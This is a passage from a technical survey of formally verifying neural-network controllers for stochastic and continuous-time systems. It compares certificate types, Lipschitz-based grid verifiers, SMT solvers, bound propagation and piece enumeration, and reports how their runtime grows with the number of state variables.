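For the pendulum, these probabilities correspond to values at unsafe states of at least 1.9 under the RSM and 12.7 under the RASM. The gap is unsurprising because the RSM's training did not penalize low values at unsafe states.

All the figures are lower bounds, so the pendulum controller may succeed more than 92.1% of the time. But the proof allows a failure in about one run out of 13, which would be unacceptable for most safety-critical equipment.

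In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues tried to repair poor controllers, each trained for 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. With the controller frozen, the loop failed on all three tasks after seven to ten rounds. When the learner could also adjust the controller, the loop verified 96.7% for the linear system after four rounds and 80.9% for collision avoidance after three. It still failed on the pendulum, which Žikelić and colleagues take as evidence that the method needs a decent controller to start from.

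The failures with frozen controllers do not prove that those controllers were unsafe. Joint training may have corrected dangerous behaviour, but it also penalises large Lipschitz constants, so it may only have made the controllers easier to verify. The certified probability is also not a reliable measure of a controller's quality. On the linear system, the repaired controller received a higher certified probability than the one given five times as much initial training.

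### Staying in the target region

An RSM proves only that the system reaches its target. To conclude that the system also stays there, Lechner and colleagues assumed that no disturbance could push it out again. For a pendulum, this amounts to assuming that the balancing problem is already solved. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) replaced the assumption with a stronger certificate.

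Let Δ be the greatest distance the system can move in one step. A stabilising ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function V, with Lipschitz constant L_V and positive numbers M, ε and δ, such that:

1. Wherever V(x) ≥ M, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε.
2. Everywhere outside the target region, V(x) ≥ M + L_V·Δ + δ.

The core is the set of states where V is at most M. It lies inside the target region by the second condition. The system reaches the core with probability 1 from any state, for the same reason that an RSM guarantees reaching a target.

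Noise may push the system out of the core, but a single step can raise V to at most M + L_V·Δ, which is still too low for a state outside the target region. To leave the region, V must climb by a further δ while its expected value is falling. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of that by

q = (M + L_V·Δ) / (M + L_V·Δ + δ),

which is less than 1. If the system does leave, it returns to the core with probability 1 and faces the same odds again. The chance of leaving N times is therefore at most q^N, and the chance of leaving infinitely often is 0. With M = 1, L_V·Δ = 4 and δ = 1, for example, q is 5/6, and the chance of 20 or more departures is at most 2.6%.

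Earlier work on probabilistic programs used a simpler certificate for the same property. Its expected value had to decrease outside the target region and not increase inside it. A grid verifier cannot use this certificate because its test always requires a decrease larger than the margin τ·K, so it cannot confirm that a function merely does not increase. Requiring a strict decrease everywhere doesn't work either, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded state space has a minimum, and its expected value cannot decrease from there. The stabilising certificate avoids the problem because it imposes no condition inside the core.

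Ansaripour and colleagues modified the linear system and the pendulum so that noise could push them out of the target region. They trained controllers and certificates together, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. The linear system took five rounds and 3,660 seconds with a mesh of 0.0007. The pendulum took four rounds and 2,619 seconds with a mesh of 0.003.

The pendulum's state space was larger, with both variables running from −3 to 3, so both grids have about 2,000 cells along each axis, or 4 million cells each. A third variable with the same range and mesh would raise the linear system's count to 27 billion, partly because each cell would have to be narrower.

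The target regions covered about 97% of the linear system's state space and 98% of the pendulum's, leaving out only two narrow strips at the edges, so the theorem alone proves only that the system eventually stays out of those strips. Ansaripour and colleagues also used the learned certificates to map smaller areas where the systems settle.

They point out that the computation their check requires grows only linearly with the size of the controller network, so it can handle networks of the size common in reinforcement learning. The number of state variables remains the bottleneck.

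### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues reduced the computation needed for verification by changing the certificate, the Lipschitz bounds and the grid. The first change is meant for high values of p. A RASM for p = 0.999999 must rise from 1 at the initial states to a million at the unsafe ones. If a network V instead represents the logarithm of the RASM, V only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. The logarithmic certificates they trained for this probability took values between about −20 and 75.

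The expected decrease condition becomes

log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε.

To check the condition between grid points, the verifier needs a bound on how much the left side can change within a cell. For every disturbance, the value of V after the next step differs by at most τ·K between a grid point and any state within the mesh τ of it, where K is now L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1). The exponential of V therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(τK). Since this bound is the same for every disturbance, the factor comes outside the expectation, and taking the logarithm shows that the left side changes by at most τ·K. The verifier accepts a cell if the left side at the grid point is smaller than the lowest value of V in the cell by more than τ·K.

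A verifier could instead compute exp(V) and test it as an ordinary RASM. But exp(V) is steepest near its upper value of 1/(1−p), so its Lipschitz constant can be 1/(1−p) times that of V. The ordinary test would subtract a margin based on this constant everywhere, even where exp(V) is nearly flat.

Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with p = 0.9999. Take K = 20, a mesh of 0.001 and a cell where V is at least 5, so that exp(V) is at least 148.4.

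- In the ordinary test, the expected next value must be below 148.4 − 0.001 × 20 × 10,000, or −51.6. No positive function can satisfy this.
- In the logarithmic test, it must be below exp(5 − 0.02), or 145.5.

The ordinary test would need a mesh of about 0.000015 to allow a value of 145.5. The logarithmic test therefore works with a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, with at least 3,600 times fewer cells for two variables and about 13 million times fewer for four.

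The saving depends on where the cell lies. For small cells, the ratio between the two meshes is about 1/((1−p)·e^V). With p = 0.9999, this is 10,000 where V is 0, about 67 where V is 5, and 1 at the unsafe level. These ratios compare two tests of the same function. A learner that trains an ordinary RASM directly may find one less steep than exp(V), so the practical gain can be smaller.

Taking logarithms makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy when there is noise. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average exponential is never below the plain average, so rare large increases count for more. Suppose a step lowers V by 2 or raises it by 1, with equal probability. V falls by 0.5 on average, which would satisfy an ordinary decrease condition, but the average of e^(−2) and e^1 is 1.43, whose logarithm is 0.36, so the logarithmic condition fails. In the experiments, the much lower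 level required at unsafe states outweighed this disadvantage.

### Tighter Lipschitz bounds from weighted norms

The second change concerns L_V and L_π. Badings and colleagues weight each hidden unit by its effect on the output and compute these weights backwards from the output.

For the earlier example network, whose hidden units receive 4a − b and b − a, the bound falls from 10 to 6 in three steps:

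1. The output counts the hidden units once and twice. The larger factor, 2, becomes the constant of the last layer, and the units get weights of 1/2 and 1.
2. Changing a by 1 changes what the hidden units receive by 4 and 1, a weighted total of 4 × 1/2 + 1 × 1 = 3. For b the total is 1.5. The larger number, 3, becomes the constant of the first layer.
3. The product of the two constants is 6.

Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights for the hidden units gives a smaller product. The computation takes one pass through the network's matrices, so it is fast enough to repeat in every round.

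Splitting each ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half lets positive and negative effects cancel. In the linear half, the effects of a through the two hidden units, 4 and −2, add up to 2, and the effects of b add up to 1, so the constant for this half is 2. The constant for the other half is still 6, and the average of the two constants is 4.

If a network has more than one hidden layer, the method splits each layer in the same way and averages over all the combinations. The networks in the experiments had three hidden layers, which gives eight combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each extra layer, but controllers and certificates usually have few layers.

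### Refining only the inconclusive cells

When a cell fails the test, the grid may be too coarse or the certificate may be wrong. Badings and colleagues separate these cases by also testing the conditions at the cell's centre, without a margin. For example, V must be at most 0 at every initial state. Suppose bound propagation gives an upper bound of 0.1 for a cell of initial states. If V is −0.05 at the centre, the bound may just be loose, and checking smaller cells could show whether the condition holds. If V is 0.02 at the centre, the certificate is invalid however fine the grid, which Badings and colleagues call a hard violation.

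A cell that has passed never needs another check for the same certificate. After a hard violation, the verifier returns all the failed points to the learner. The learner keeps counterexamples in sets of fixed size and randomly replaces some of them each round, so that a round with many violations does not dominate the training data.

The verifier also chooses how finely to split each cell. Suppose K is 20 and V falls by 0.03 in expectation at a grid point. If we ignore how V varies within the cell, the test needs a mesh below 0.0015. Repeatedly halving a mesh of 0.01 would take three rounds of checks, but the verifier can calculate the right size from the first result. It then replaces the cell with about 7 smaller ones along each axis, or 49 in total with two variables and 2,401 with four. Ansaripour and colleagues also used local refinement, as Badings and colleagues note, but did not adjust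 the split to the size of each violation.

### Which changes made the difference

Badings and colleagues measured the effect of the first two changes by switching them on and off. For the baseline with neither change, they reimplemented the RASM method in their own software and ran it on the same machine, a server with a much newer graphics card than the one Lechner and colleagues had used. They ran every setting ten times with different random seeds. A setting counted as a failure if three or more of the ten runs took longer than 30 minutes. For the pendulum, the average runtimes in seconds were:

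| Required probability | Neither change | Tighter Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithmic certificate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 721 | 108 | 226 | 77 |
| 90% | failed | 191 | 229 | 71 |
| 95% | failed | failed | 235 | 72 |
| 99% | failed | failed | 216 | 85 |
| 99.9% | failed | failed | 221 | 99 |
| 99.99% | failed | failed | 239 | 107 |
| 99.9999% | failed | failed | 218 | 137 |

With the logarithmic certificate, the runtime hardly depends on the required probability. This agrees with the theory, in which the smallest possible L_V grows with log(1/(1−p)) instead of 1/(1−p). The tighter Lipschitz bounds save time at every probability, but on their own they only move the point of failure from 90% to 95%.

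The pattern is similar on the other two-variable tasks. In a version of the linear system with a harder arrangement of regions, the baseline failed even at 80%, and only both changes together got beyond 99%. All the variants ran in the same framework, so the experiment doesn't show how much local refinement contributed.

The comparison also puts the baseline at a disadvantage by giving it less time than the original experiments did. Žikelić and colleagues verified 92.1% for the pendulum with a three-hour limit, six times as long.

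With both changes, Badings and colleagues then moved to more state variables:

| State variables | Systems | Highest probability verified | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 99.9999% on all four | 42 to 175 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9999% on one, 99.99% on the other | about 300 to 520 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs | up to 90 minutes |

One of the three-variable systems is a triple integrator, an enlarged version of the linear system. Logarithmic certificates alone also worked on it but took more than twice as long. The other is a robot moving in a plane. Every variant except the full combination failed on it at all probabilities.

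The loop also depends on manually chosen settings. To test this, Badings and colleagues took controllers from four other reinforcement learning algorithms that had not trained them to have small Lipschitz constants. They required a probability of 99.9999% and tried two combinations of learner settings. The first failed on 5 of the 12 pendulum controllers. The second verified all the pendulum controllers but failed on some controllers trained for a million steps on collision avoidance and the difficult linear system. Longer training tended to make verification slightly slower, possibly because it increased the controllers' reward at the expense of smoothness.

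### Value functions as candidate certificates

The learner usually trains the certificate from scratch, although the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO has already trained a closely related function, the value network, alongside the controller. This network estimates J(x), the expected discounted sum of future rewards from state x. Žikelić and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each step in the target region and −1 for each step in an unsafe region, with a discount factor of 0.99.

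At any other state the reward is 0, so J(x) is 0.99 times the expected value of J after the next step. Where J is positive, it rises by about 1% per step in expectation. J never exceeds 100, the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step. So 100 − J is nonnegative and falls in expectation, as an RSM must, provided J is continuous and stays above some positive number outside the target.

The same function can bound the probability of entering an unsafe state, but discounting loosens the bound. Suppose a controller always reaches the target in 20 steps and stays there. At the start J is 100 × 0.99^20, or about 82, so the certificate starts at about 18. If a run ends when it enters an unsafe state, J is −1 there and the certificate is 101. Ville's inequality then gives a bound of about 18%, although this controller never fails. A discount factor of 0.999 would reduce the bound to about 2%.

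A value network is also only an estimate of J. Where J is 50, J should rise by about 0.5 in the next step, and errors of just over 0.25 at both the current and next states can cancel that rise. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee such accuracy, particularly in states that the controller rarely visits. A value network can still give the learner a good starting point, but the verifier has to check the result over the same grid as any other candidate.

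### What small benchmarks can show about scaling

None of these experiments has more than four state variables. Badings and colleagues reached four by combining all three of their changes, in an experiment they describe as preliminary. They list the dimension of the state space as a limitation of their method.

The fairest comparison across dimensions is between the linear system and the triple integrator, which has one more variable. The average runtime rises from 52 to 522 seconds at a required probability of 99%, and from 42 to 454 seconds at 99.9999%, so the extra variable multiplies the runtime by about ten. The 90-minute limit for the four-variable system is about ten times higher again. If each further variable also multiplied the runtime by ten, a system with six variables would take about six days and a quadrotor with twelve about 17,000 years.

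That extrapolation is weak and probably too optimistic. With a fixed mesh of 0.01, going from two variables to three multiplies the number of cells by about 340. The observed runtime grew only by a factor of ten because training and other overheads make up a large share of the short runs, and local refinement avoids many of the cells. As the grid grows, the overheads matter less, so the runtime should follow the number of cells more closely. Badings and colleagues also chose separate settings for each of the three-variable systems, and different settings could have changed the factor considerably.

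The failure rate rises along with runtime. Half of the runs on the four-variable system failed, so an engineer who restarted after every failure would need two attempts on average. A timeout doesn't show which part of the loop caused it. The verifier may have run out of time on a valid certificate, or the learner may never have found one, in which case a faster verifier would not help. Badings and colleagues suggest that a better learner and better-chosen counterexamples could improve the results.

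Small benchmarks are more informative about changes that keep the dimension fixed. The pendulum runs compare four versions of the method on the same task and hardware, with ten seeds each, and the differences between versions are far larger than the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that verification no longer has to be slow when the required probability is high. The benchmarks cannot establish how quickly the amount of computation grows with dimension, because they cover only three different dimensions, with a single system at the highest, which is too few to fit a trend. For systems with many more variables, splitting the problem into smaller proofs or verifying the networks without a grid is more promising.

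## Experiments with constraint solvers, bound propagation and exact enumeration

A grid verifier relies mainly on Lipschitz constants to cover the states between grid points. A verifier that makes fuller use of the networks' weights can prove a condition over a large region at once, or find exactly where a network's formula changes. Researchers have used such methods to verify neural barrier certificates for systems with up to eight state variables, though the largest of these have no noise.

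Most of the experiments concern continuous time, where the state cannot jump. A system that starts where B ≤ 0 can then leave that region only by crossing the surface B = 0, so it is enough for B to be falling everywhere on that surface. Take the system

ẋ = −x + y, ẏ = −x − y,

which spirals inward to the origin. For the candidate B = x² + y² − 1, the rate of change Ḃ is −2(x² + y²), which equals −2 everywhere on the circle B = 0. No run that starts inside the circle ever leaves it. When B is a neural network, this step needs a solver.

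### Searching for a violation

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that there are none. To check a barrier certificate, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, give the solver the negation of the certificate's conditions. A state is a counterexample if at least one of these holds:

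- It is an initial state and B > 0.
- It is an unsafe state and B ≤ 0.
- B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0.

For the circle, the third line becomes "x² + y² = 1 and −2(x² + y²) ≥ 0", which has no solution. If none of the three lines has a solution, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the solver returns a state that the learner can train on.

The tool Fossil 2.0 uses the solver Z3 for polynomial formulas and dReal for formulas with sines, exponentials or similar functions. dReal never misses a violation, but it works with a small numerical tolerance and may return a state that violates only a slightly loosened version of the formula. Fossil can therefore keep retraining a certificate that is already valid, though it never accepts an invalid one. A single counterexample gives the learner little information, so Fossil adds random points around it and follows the gradient towards states where the violation is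 worse.

Edwards and colleagues ran Fossil ten times on each of their benchmarks. Three of these were plain safety problems:

| State variables | Certificate | Successful runs | Average time | Of which verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 tanh units | 100% | 3.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | 15 tanh units | 90% | 11.9 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| 8 | 10 linear units | 70% | 52.0 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

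Eight variables is a high dimension for a formal proof, but that certificate's units are linear. B is therefore a linear function, and the solver's formula is far simpler than it would be for a network with nonlinear units. Edwards and colleagues warn that SMT solving over nonlinear arithmetic does not generally scale well with dimension.

Mixed-integer programming is an alternative for ReLU networks. Its solvers optimise a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and outputs h = max(0, z). One extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, is enough to describe it:

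h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If a is 0, the first and third force h = 0. A network with n units needs n such variables, and in the worst case the solver has to try all 2^n combinations. This count does not depend on the number of state variables, so small networks can be manageable even in high dimensions, while 100 units could already be too many in two dimensions.

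### Supermartingales in an SMT solver

Noise adds an expected value to the formula. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) handle this in discrete time by deriving a symbolic expression for the expected next value of V, a stochastic barrier function. V is scaled to be at least 1 at every bad state, so its value at the initial state is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

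One of their examples is a robot on a line that starts at position 10. At each step it moves back by 2 or forward by 1, with equal probability. It stops once its position is negative, and any position above 100 is hazardous. The expected next value is the average of V(x − 2) and V(x + 1), so Z3 can check the condition by searching for an x at which this average exceeds V(x). Unlike a check on a grid, this search covers an unbounded state space.

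The best linear certificate gives an upper bound of 9.9% on the robot's chance of reaching the hazard. A network with three ReLU units lowers the bound to 2.9%, and Z3 took about 5 seconds to check the network. Both bounds are extremely loose, since the function 1.618^(x − 101) gives a bound below 10^(−18). This function's average next value equals its present value, because half of 1.618^(−2) plus half of 1.618 is 1. Three ReLU units cannot closely approximate such a steep exponential. The function's logarithm is a straight line, so a logarithmic certificate of the kind Badings and colleagues use would need no hidden units.

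All the networks in these experiments had one to four hidden units, and the slowest check took 85 seconds on average. When the learner estimated the expected value from random samples instead of using the symbolic expression, its final bounds were nearly as good. They were still sound because Z3 checked the exact condition.

### Bounding a region and splitting it if necessary

Bound propagation avoids the search over combinations of units by accepting bounds that may be loose. For example, a certificate might require g(x) = ReLU(x) − x to stay below 1.5 on the interval from −1 to 1. Plain interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) and −x separately. Each is at most 1, so the bound on g is 2 and the test is inconclusive.

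One remedy is to split the interval at 0. On the left half ReLU(x) is 0, and on the right half −x is at most 0, so the bound is 1 on both halves and the test passes. The other remedy, linear bound propagation, keeps the bound as a function of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, so g is at most (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2, which is at most 1. Here this gives the exact maximum without a split.

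Branch-and-bound combines the two: it bounds a region, splits it only if the result is inconclusive, and repeats. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, apply it to control barrier functions in continuous time. The condition involves the gradient of B multiplied by the system's dynamics, so they need bounds on a product as well as on the network:

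1. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. On each simplex they compute linear bounds on B and on every component of its gradient.
3. They replace the dynamics by a linear approximation plus a guaranteed bound on its error.
4. They bound each product using the ranges of its factors. If a is at least a₁ and b is at least b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0, which rearranges to ab ≥ a₁b + ab₁ − a₁b₁. The right side is linear in a and b.
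5. If the resulting bound proves the condition, the simplex is finished. If the opposite bound proves a violation, the certificate is invalid. Otherwise they cut the simplex in half across its longest edge and start again.

They ran six benchmarks on a desktop computer with an old consumer graphics card, and compared four of them with dReal on the same trained networks:

| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
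|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 seconds | not applicable |

The fourth network has 512 hidden units, far more than a search over combinations could be expected to handle. However, the number of regions seems to grow quickly with the number of state variables. The last two rows show the systems with a control input. One has two state variables, and the other, a cart that balances a pole, has four. The run with 3 million regions is presumably the cart, so two more variables would have multiplied the number of regions by more than 600.

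The splits concentrate where B is close to zero or the decrease condition holds only narrowly. Verification therefore takes little computation when the certificate has a comfortable margin, but can take a great deal when it is barely valid.

Bounding the gradient of a ReLU network is also difficult because the gradient does not exist at the kinks. In 2024, Hu and co-workers proposed a symbolic bound on the derivative that treats the slope of a ReLU as 0 on one side of the kink and 1 on the other. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that this assumption is not rigorous enough to prove that a system stays in a region. Vertovec and colleagues did not face this problem because they used smooth tanh units in all their experiments.

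### Noise in continuous time

A system with continuous noise needs bounds on second derivatives too. If the state x drifts at rate f(x) and noise of strength s(x) acts on it, the expected rate of change of V is

f(x)·V′(x) + ½·s(x)²·V″(x).

The second term can determine whether V rises or falls. Suppose the state x grows at rate 0.4x and the controller adds noise of strength x. Away from zero, V = |x|^0.1 rises at rate 0.04·V because of the growth and falls at rate 0.045·V because of the noise, so it falls overall. The noise stabilises a system that would otherwise grow without limit. A verifier that ignored the second term would wrongly conclude that V rises. A proof for a discrete-time version of the system would not show that the continuous-time system is stable, because the two versions can grow or decay at different rates.

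In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina check this condition by interval bound propagation. Their certificates have two hidden layers of 32 smooth units. For the pendulum they start with 400 intervals per variable, or 160,000 cells, and split every inconclusive cell in half along each variable, up to five times. They report that the bounds on the expected rate of change are much looser than those on V itself, so inconclusive cells are common.

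Two features of their training make verification easier. A penalty keeps the network's weights small, which tightens the bounds. They also train for a stricter requirement than the one they need to prove. To prove a 90% chance of reaching the target safely, they train V to rise by a factor of 40 between initial and unsafe states, which would be enough for 97.5%, so the proof can still succeed when the bounds are somewhat loose.

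Each verification took 15 seconds on average for the pendulum, and training needed about 3 of them. For a second system, each took 21 seconds on average, and training needed about 11. Both systems have two state variables, so each split turns one cell into 4, and five rounds of splitting could turn a single cell into about 1,000. With six state variables, each split turns one cell into 64, and five rounds could produce about a billion.

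### Listing the linear pieces of a ReLU barrier

An exact verifier can check a ReLU network one linear piece at a time. In continuous time without noise, it needs to check Ḃ only on the pieces that meet the boundary B = 0. Take a network with two inputs and three hidden units,

B(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y − 1) − 1.

The three units switch on or off along the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = −1, which divide the plane into seven pieces. The eighth on-off combination, with all three units on, is impossible because x + y cannot be below −1 when x and y are both positive.

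The search for boundary pieces starts with one point on each side of the boundary. B is −1 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1) and 0 halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). The first two units are on at this midpoint, which gives the first boundary piece. The verifier then flips one unit at a time and uses a linear program to test whether the resulting piece exists and contains a state with B = 0. It repeats this from every new boundary piece until it finds no more.

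For the spiralling system from the beginning of this section, the results are:

| Units that are on | B | Part of the boundary | Highest Ḃ there |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and second | x + y − 1 | from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 |
| first | x − 1 | from (1, 0) to (1, −2) | −1 |
| first and third | −y − 2 | from (1, −2) to (0, −2) | −1 |
| third | −x − y − 2 | from (0, −2) to (−2, 0) | 0 |
| second and third | −x − 2 | from (−2, 0) to (−2, 1) | −2 |
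| second | y − 1 | from (−2, 1) to (0, 1) | 1 |
| none | −1 | none | not needed |

The boundary is a hexagon, and B rises on part of its top edge. For example, at (−1.5, 1), y grows at rate 0.5 and the system leaves the hexagon. The candidate is therefore invalid, although the circle showed that the same system has a valid barrier certificate. If the system rotated a quarter as fast, all six edges would pass, with Ḃ at most −0.5.

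Here the dynamics are linear, so Ḃ reaches its maximum on each edge at one of the endpoints. With nonlinear dynamics, the verifier has to solve a small nonlinear problem on each piece. Ren and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about the boundary, such piece-by-piece checks are exact for ReLU networks, including at the corners. The system can never leave the region if and only if Ḃ ≤ 0 on every full face that a piece contributes to the boundary.

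*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had already given an exact condition, but it required a separate check for every combination of pieces that meet at a corner, so ten pieces sharing a corner required 1,023 checks. Ren and colleagues compared this method with their own on 24 candidates with two to six state variables. Their method settled all 24, finding 17 valid and 7 invalid. The older method verified five, all with two variables, and ran out of memory on several of the others.

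### How the number of pieces grows

With one hidden layer of n units and two state variables, each unit switches along a straight line, which crosses a convex boundary at most twice, so the boundary has at most 2n pieces. With d variables, the whole space can have about n^d pieces, but the boundary has one dimension fewer, so a reasonably smooth one should meet roughly n^(d−1) of them. Extra layers add more pieces, because the switching surface of a second-layer unit bends wherever it crosses that of a first-layer unit.

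Ren and colleagues counted the boundary pieces of their trained networks:

| Hidden layers | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48 | 168 | 1,204 |
| 64 | 98 | 1,109 | not tested |
| 96 | 146 | 2,584 | not tested |
| 32, 32 | 80 | 878 | not tested |
| 96, 96 | 348 | 15,558 | not tested |

Each column is a different system, so the comparison across dimensions is rough, but the first three rows fit the theory fairly well. With two variables, the number of boundary pieces is proportional to the width, and with three it grows faster than the square of the width. With six variables, a network with two layers of only 12 units had 7,728 boundary pieces. Finding them took 8.6 hours, and the rest of the run took 13 seconds.

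The search itself can be much faster. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, verify control barrier functions. They move from piece to neighbouring piece as in the example above, try a cheap sufficient test on each, and call dReal only if that test fails. Their results include:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Boundary pieces | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a polynomial benchmark | 2 | 2 of 512 units | 15 | 3.3 seconds | 631 seconds |
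| Drone avoiding a tree trunk | 3 | 1 of 128 units | 5,778 | 20.6 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Eight-variable benchmark | 8 | 2 of 8 units | 73 | 0.5 seconds | over 3 hours |
| Eight-variable benchmark | 8 | 4 of 16 units | 3,984 | 22.4 seconds | over 3 hours |

dReal and Z3 needed more than three hours on every one of these. A uniform grid with a mesh of 0.01 would need about 7 × 10^20 cells for eight variables that each run from 0 to 1, so 22 seconds is a large advance. It depends on the barrier having few boundary pieces, however, and the first row shows that this need not follow from the size of the network. That one has over a thousand hidden units and only 15 boundary pieces.

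### Training networks that are easy to verify

Zhang and colleagues therefore train the barrier to have fewer boundary pieces. The number of pieces gives no gradient to train on, so they instead cluster the training points where B is close to zero and penalise points in the same cluster for having different units on. They replace the sharp switch between on and off with a smooth curve so that gradient descent can reduce this penalty. The penalty applies only within clusters because opposite sides of a safe region may need different units.

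On a spacecraft docking task with six state variables, the strongest penalty had these effects:

- For two layers of 8 units, the number of boundary pieces fell from 2,868 to 418.
- For four layers of 8 units, it fell from 6,371 to 627.
- For two layers of 16 units, verification timed out without the penalty. The count was 204,175 with the weakest penalty and 13,930 with the strongest.

In the first two cases, the barrier still covered as much of the safe region as before. On the drone task, one of the four networks lost about 6% of its coverage, so a simpler boundary can reduce coverage. In this six-dimensional task, doubling the width from 8 to 16 units with the weakest penalty multiplied the number of pieces by 74.

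Like the Lipschitz penalty in grid-based training, each of these penalties reduces the kind of complexity that slows down its verifier. A network trained for one verifier may therefore be a poor candidate for another, because the number of linear pieces in a function does not determine how steep it is.

### Why counterexamples are cheaper than proofs

A single state that violates a certificate's conditions is enough to refute it, and an optimiser can often find one by gradient ascent on the violation from a few starting points. A failed search does not prove the certificate valid, because there may be a violation in a region the search did not cover. A proof has to rule out violations in every region, including those where the condition holds by the narrowest margin.

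Ren and colleagues use this difference for nonlinear systems by first running an ordinary optimiser on each piece and calling dReal only if the optimiser finds no violation. Two of their candidates for the six-variable system have similar numbers of boundary pieces. After listing the pieces, the verifier took 13 seconds to refute the invalid candidate, which has 7,728 pieces, and about 20 minutes to prove the valid one, which has 7,087. Their algorithm lists all the pieces before it checks any, so it took hours to reach either verdict. Checking each piece as soon as it is found would often expose an invalid certificate much earlier.

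In a learner-verifier loop most candidates are wrong, so quick refutation saves a lot of time in the early rounds. The last round needs a full proof, and this is where the exponential cost returns:

- For SMT and mixed-integer solvers, the main exponent is the number of units whose on-off state is undecided. With nonlinear dynamics the dimension comes back as a second one, since dReal also works by splitting boxes in the state space.
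- For branch-and-bound, the exponent is still the number of state variables, but it applies only to the parts of the space where the bounds are inconclusive.
- For exact enumeration, the base is the width of the network instead of the number of grid intervals per axis, and the exponent grows with both dimension and depth.

An engineer can choose the width and depth of a certificate but not the dimension of the system, so the first and third trades are attractive when a small network is expressive enough. The eight-variable proofs depend on having such a network.

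They also assume there is no noise. Checking only the boundary works because a continuous run has to pass through it. In discrete time, a single step can take the system from well inside the safe region to well outside, so a verifier for a reach-avoid supermartingale has to cover a region of full dimension. Averaging over disturbances also generally gives the expected next value many more kinks than the network has, or none if the noise smooths them out. Exact enumeration therefore does not directly apply to the stochastic systems in the grid experiments, which still have at most four state variables.

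## Splitting the task or the system into smaller proofs

When one proof is too large, engineers can split the task or the system. To split the task, they break a long route into short legs and give each leg its own controller and certificate. To split the system, they give each physical part, such as each truck in a convoy, its own certificate. Both approaches make each proof easier, but only splitting the system reduces the number of state variables per proof, and with it the exponent in the computation required.

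### A graph of subtasks

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) splits a task in which a simulated agent moves through a square building with nine rooms. The state is the agent's position, given by two variables that each range from 0 to 3. The agent starts near the centre of the bottom left room and must reach the centre of the top right one without touching a wall, while noise disturbs every step. The learner-verifier loop for reach-avoid supermartingales (RASMs) timed out on the whole task, and its initial controller occasionally hit a wall in simulation.

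Their algorithm, CLAPS, works on a graph instead. Each node is a small square in the middle of a room. Each edge is the reach-avoid task of getting from any state in one square to another square without touching the walls of the rooms involved. For each edge, the loop trains a controller and a RASM, and a binary search finds the highest success probability that the verifier can prove. The agent follows one edge's controller until it enters the next square, then switches to the next controller.

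An edge's guarantee holds from every state in its starting square, however the agent got there, so the edge probabilities multiply even if failures on different edges are not independent. Three edges at 0.95 each give about 0.857, and ten give about 0.60. A guarantee of 0.95 over three edges requires about 0.983 per edge, which raises the value each edge's certificate must reach at unsafe states from 20 to 59.

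CLAPS visits the nodes in order and stores the best product over all routes into each node. If that product is below the probability the user requires, CLAPS doesn't train any edges out of the node. In the nine rooms, the best route goes up one room (72.3%), right two rooms (61.5%) and up one more (74.5%), for an overall guarantee of 33.0%. A route through the central room would have guaranteed at most 26%. The simplest-looking route, through the bottom right room, failed because the loop could not verify a way onward from that room.

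Splitting a task into smaller steps can weaken the guarantee. CLAPS proved a success probability of at least 57.7% for going directly from the start to the bottom right room, two rooms away. Splitting the route at the room in between lowers that bound to 75.1% × 71.4%, or 53.6%.

A guarantee of 33% is too low for practical use, but it is only a lower bound, and none of the simulated runs that Žikelić and colleagues plot hit a wall. CLAPS had up to four hours for each edge, so some of its advantage over the direct attempt may come from extra computation.

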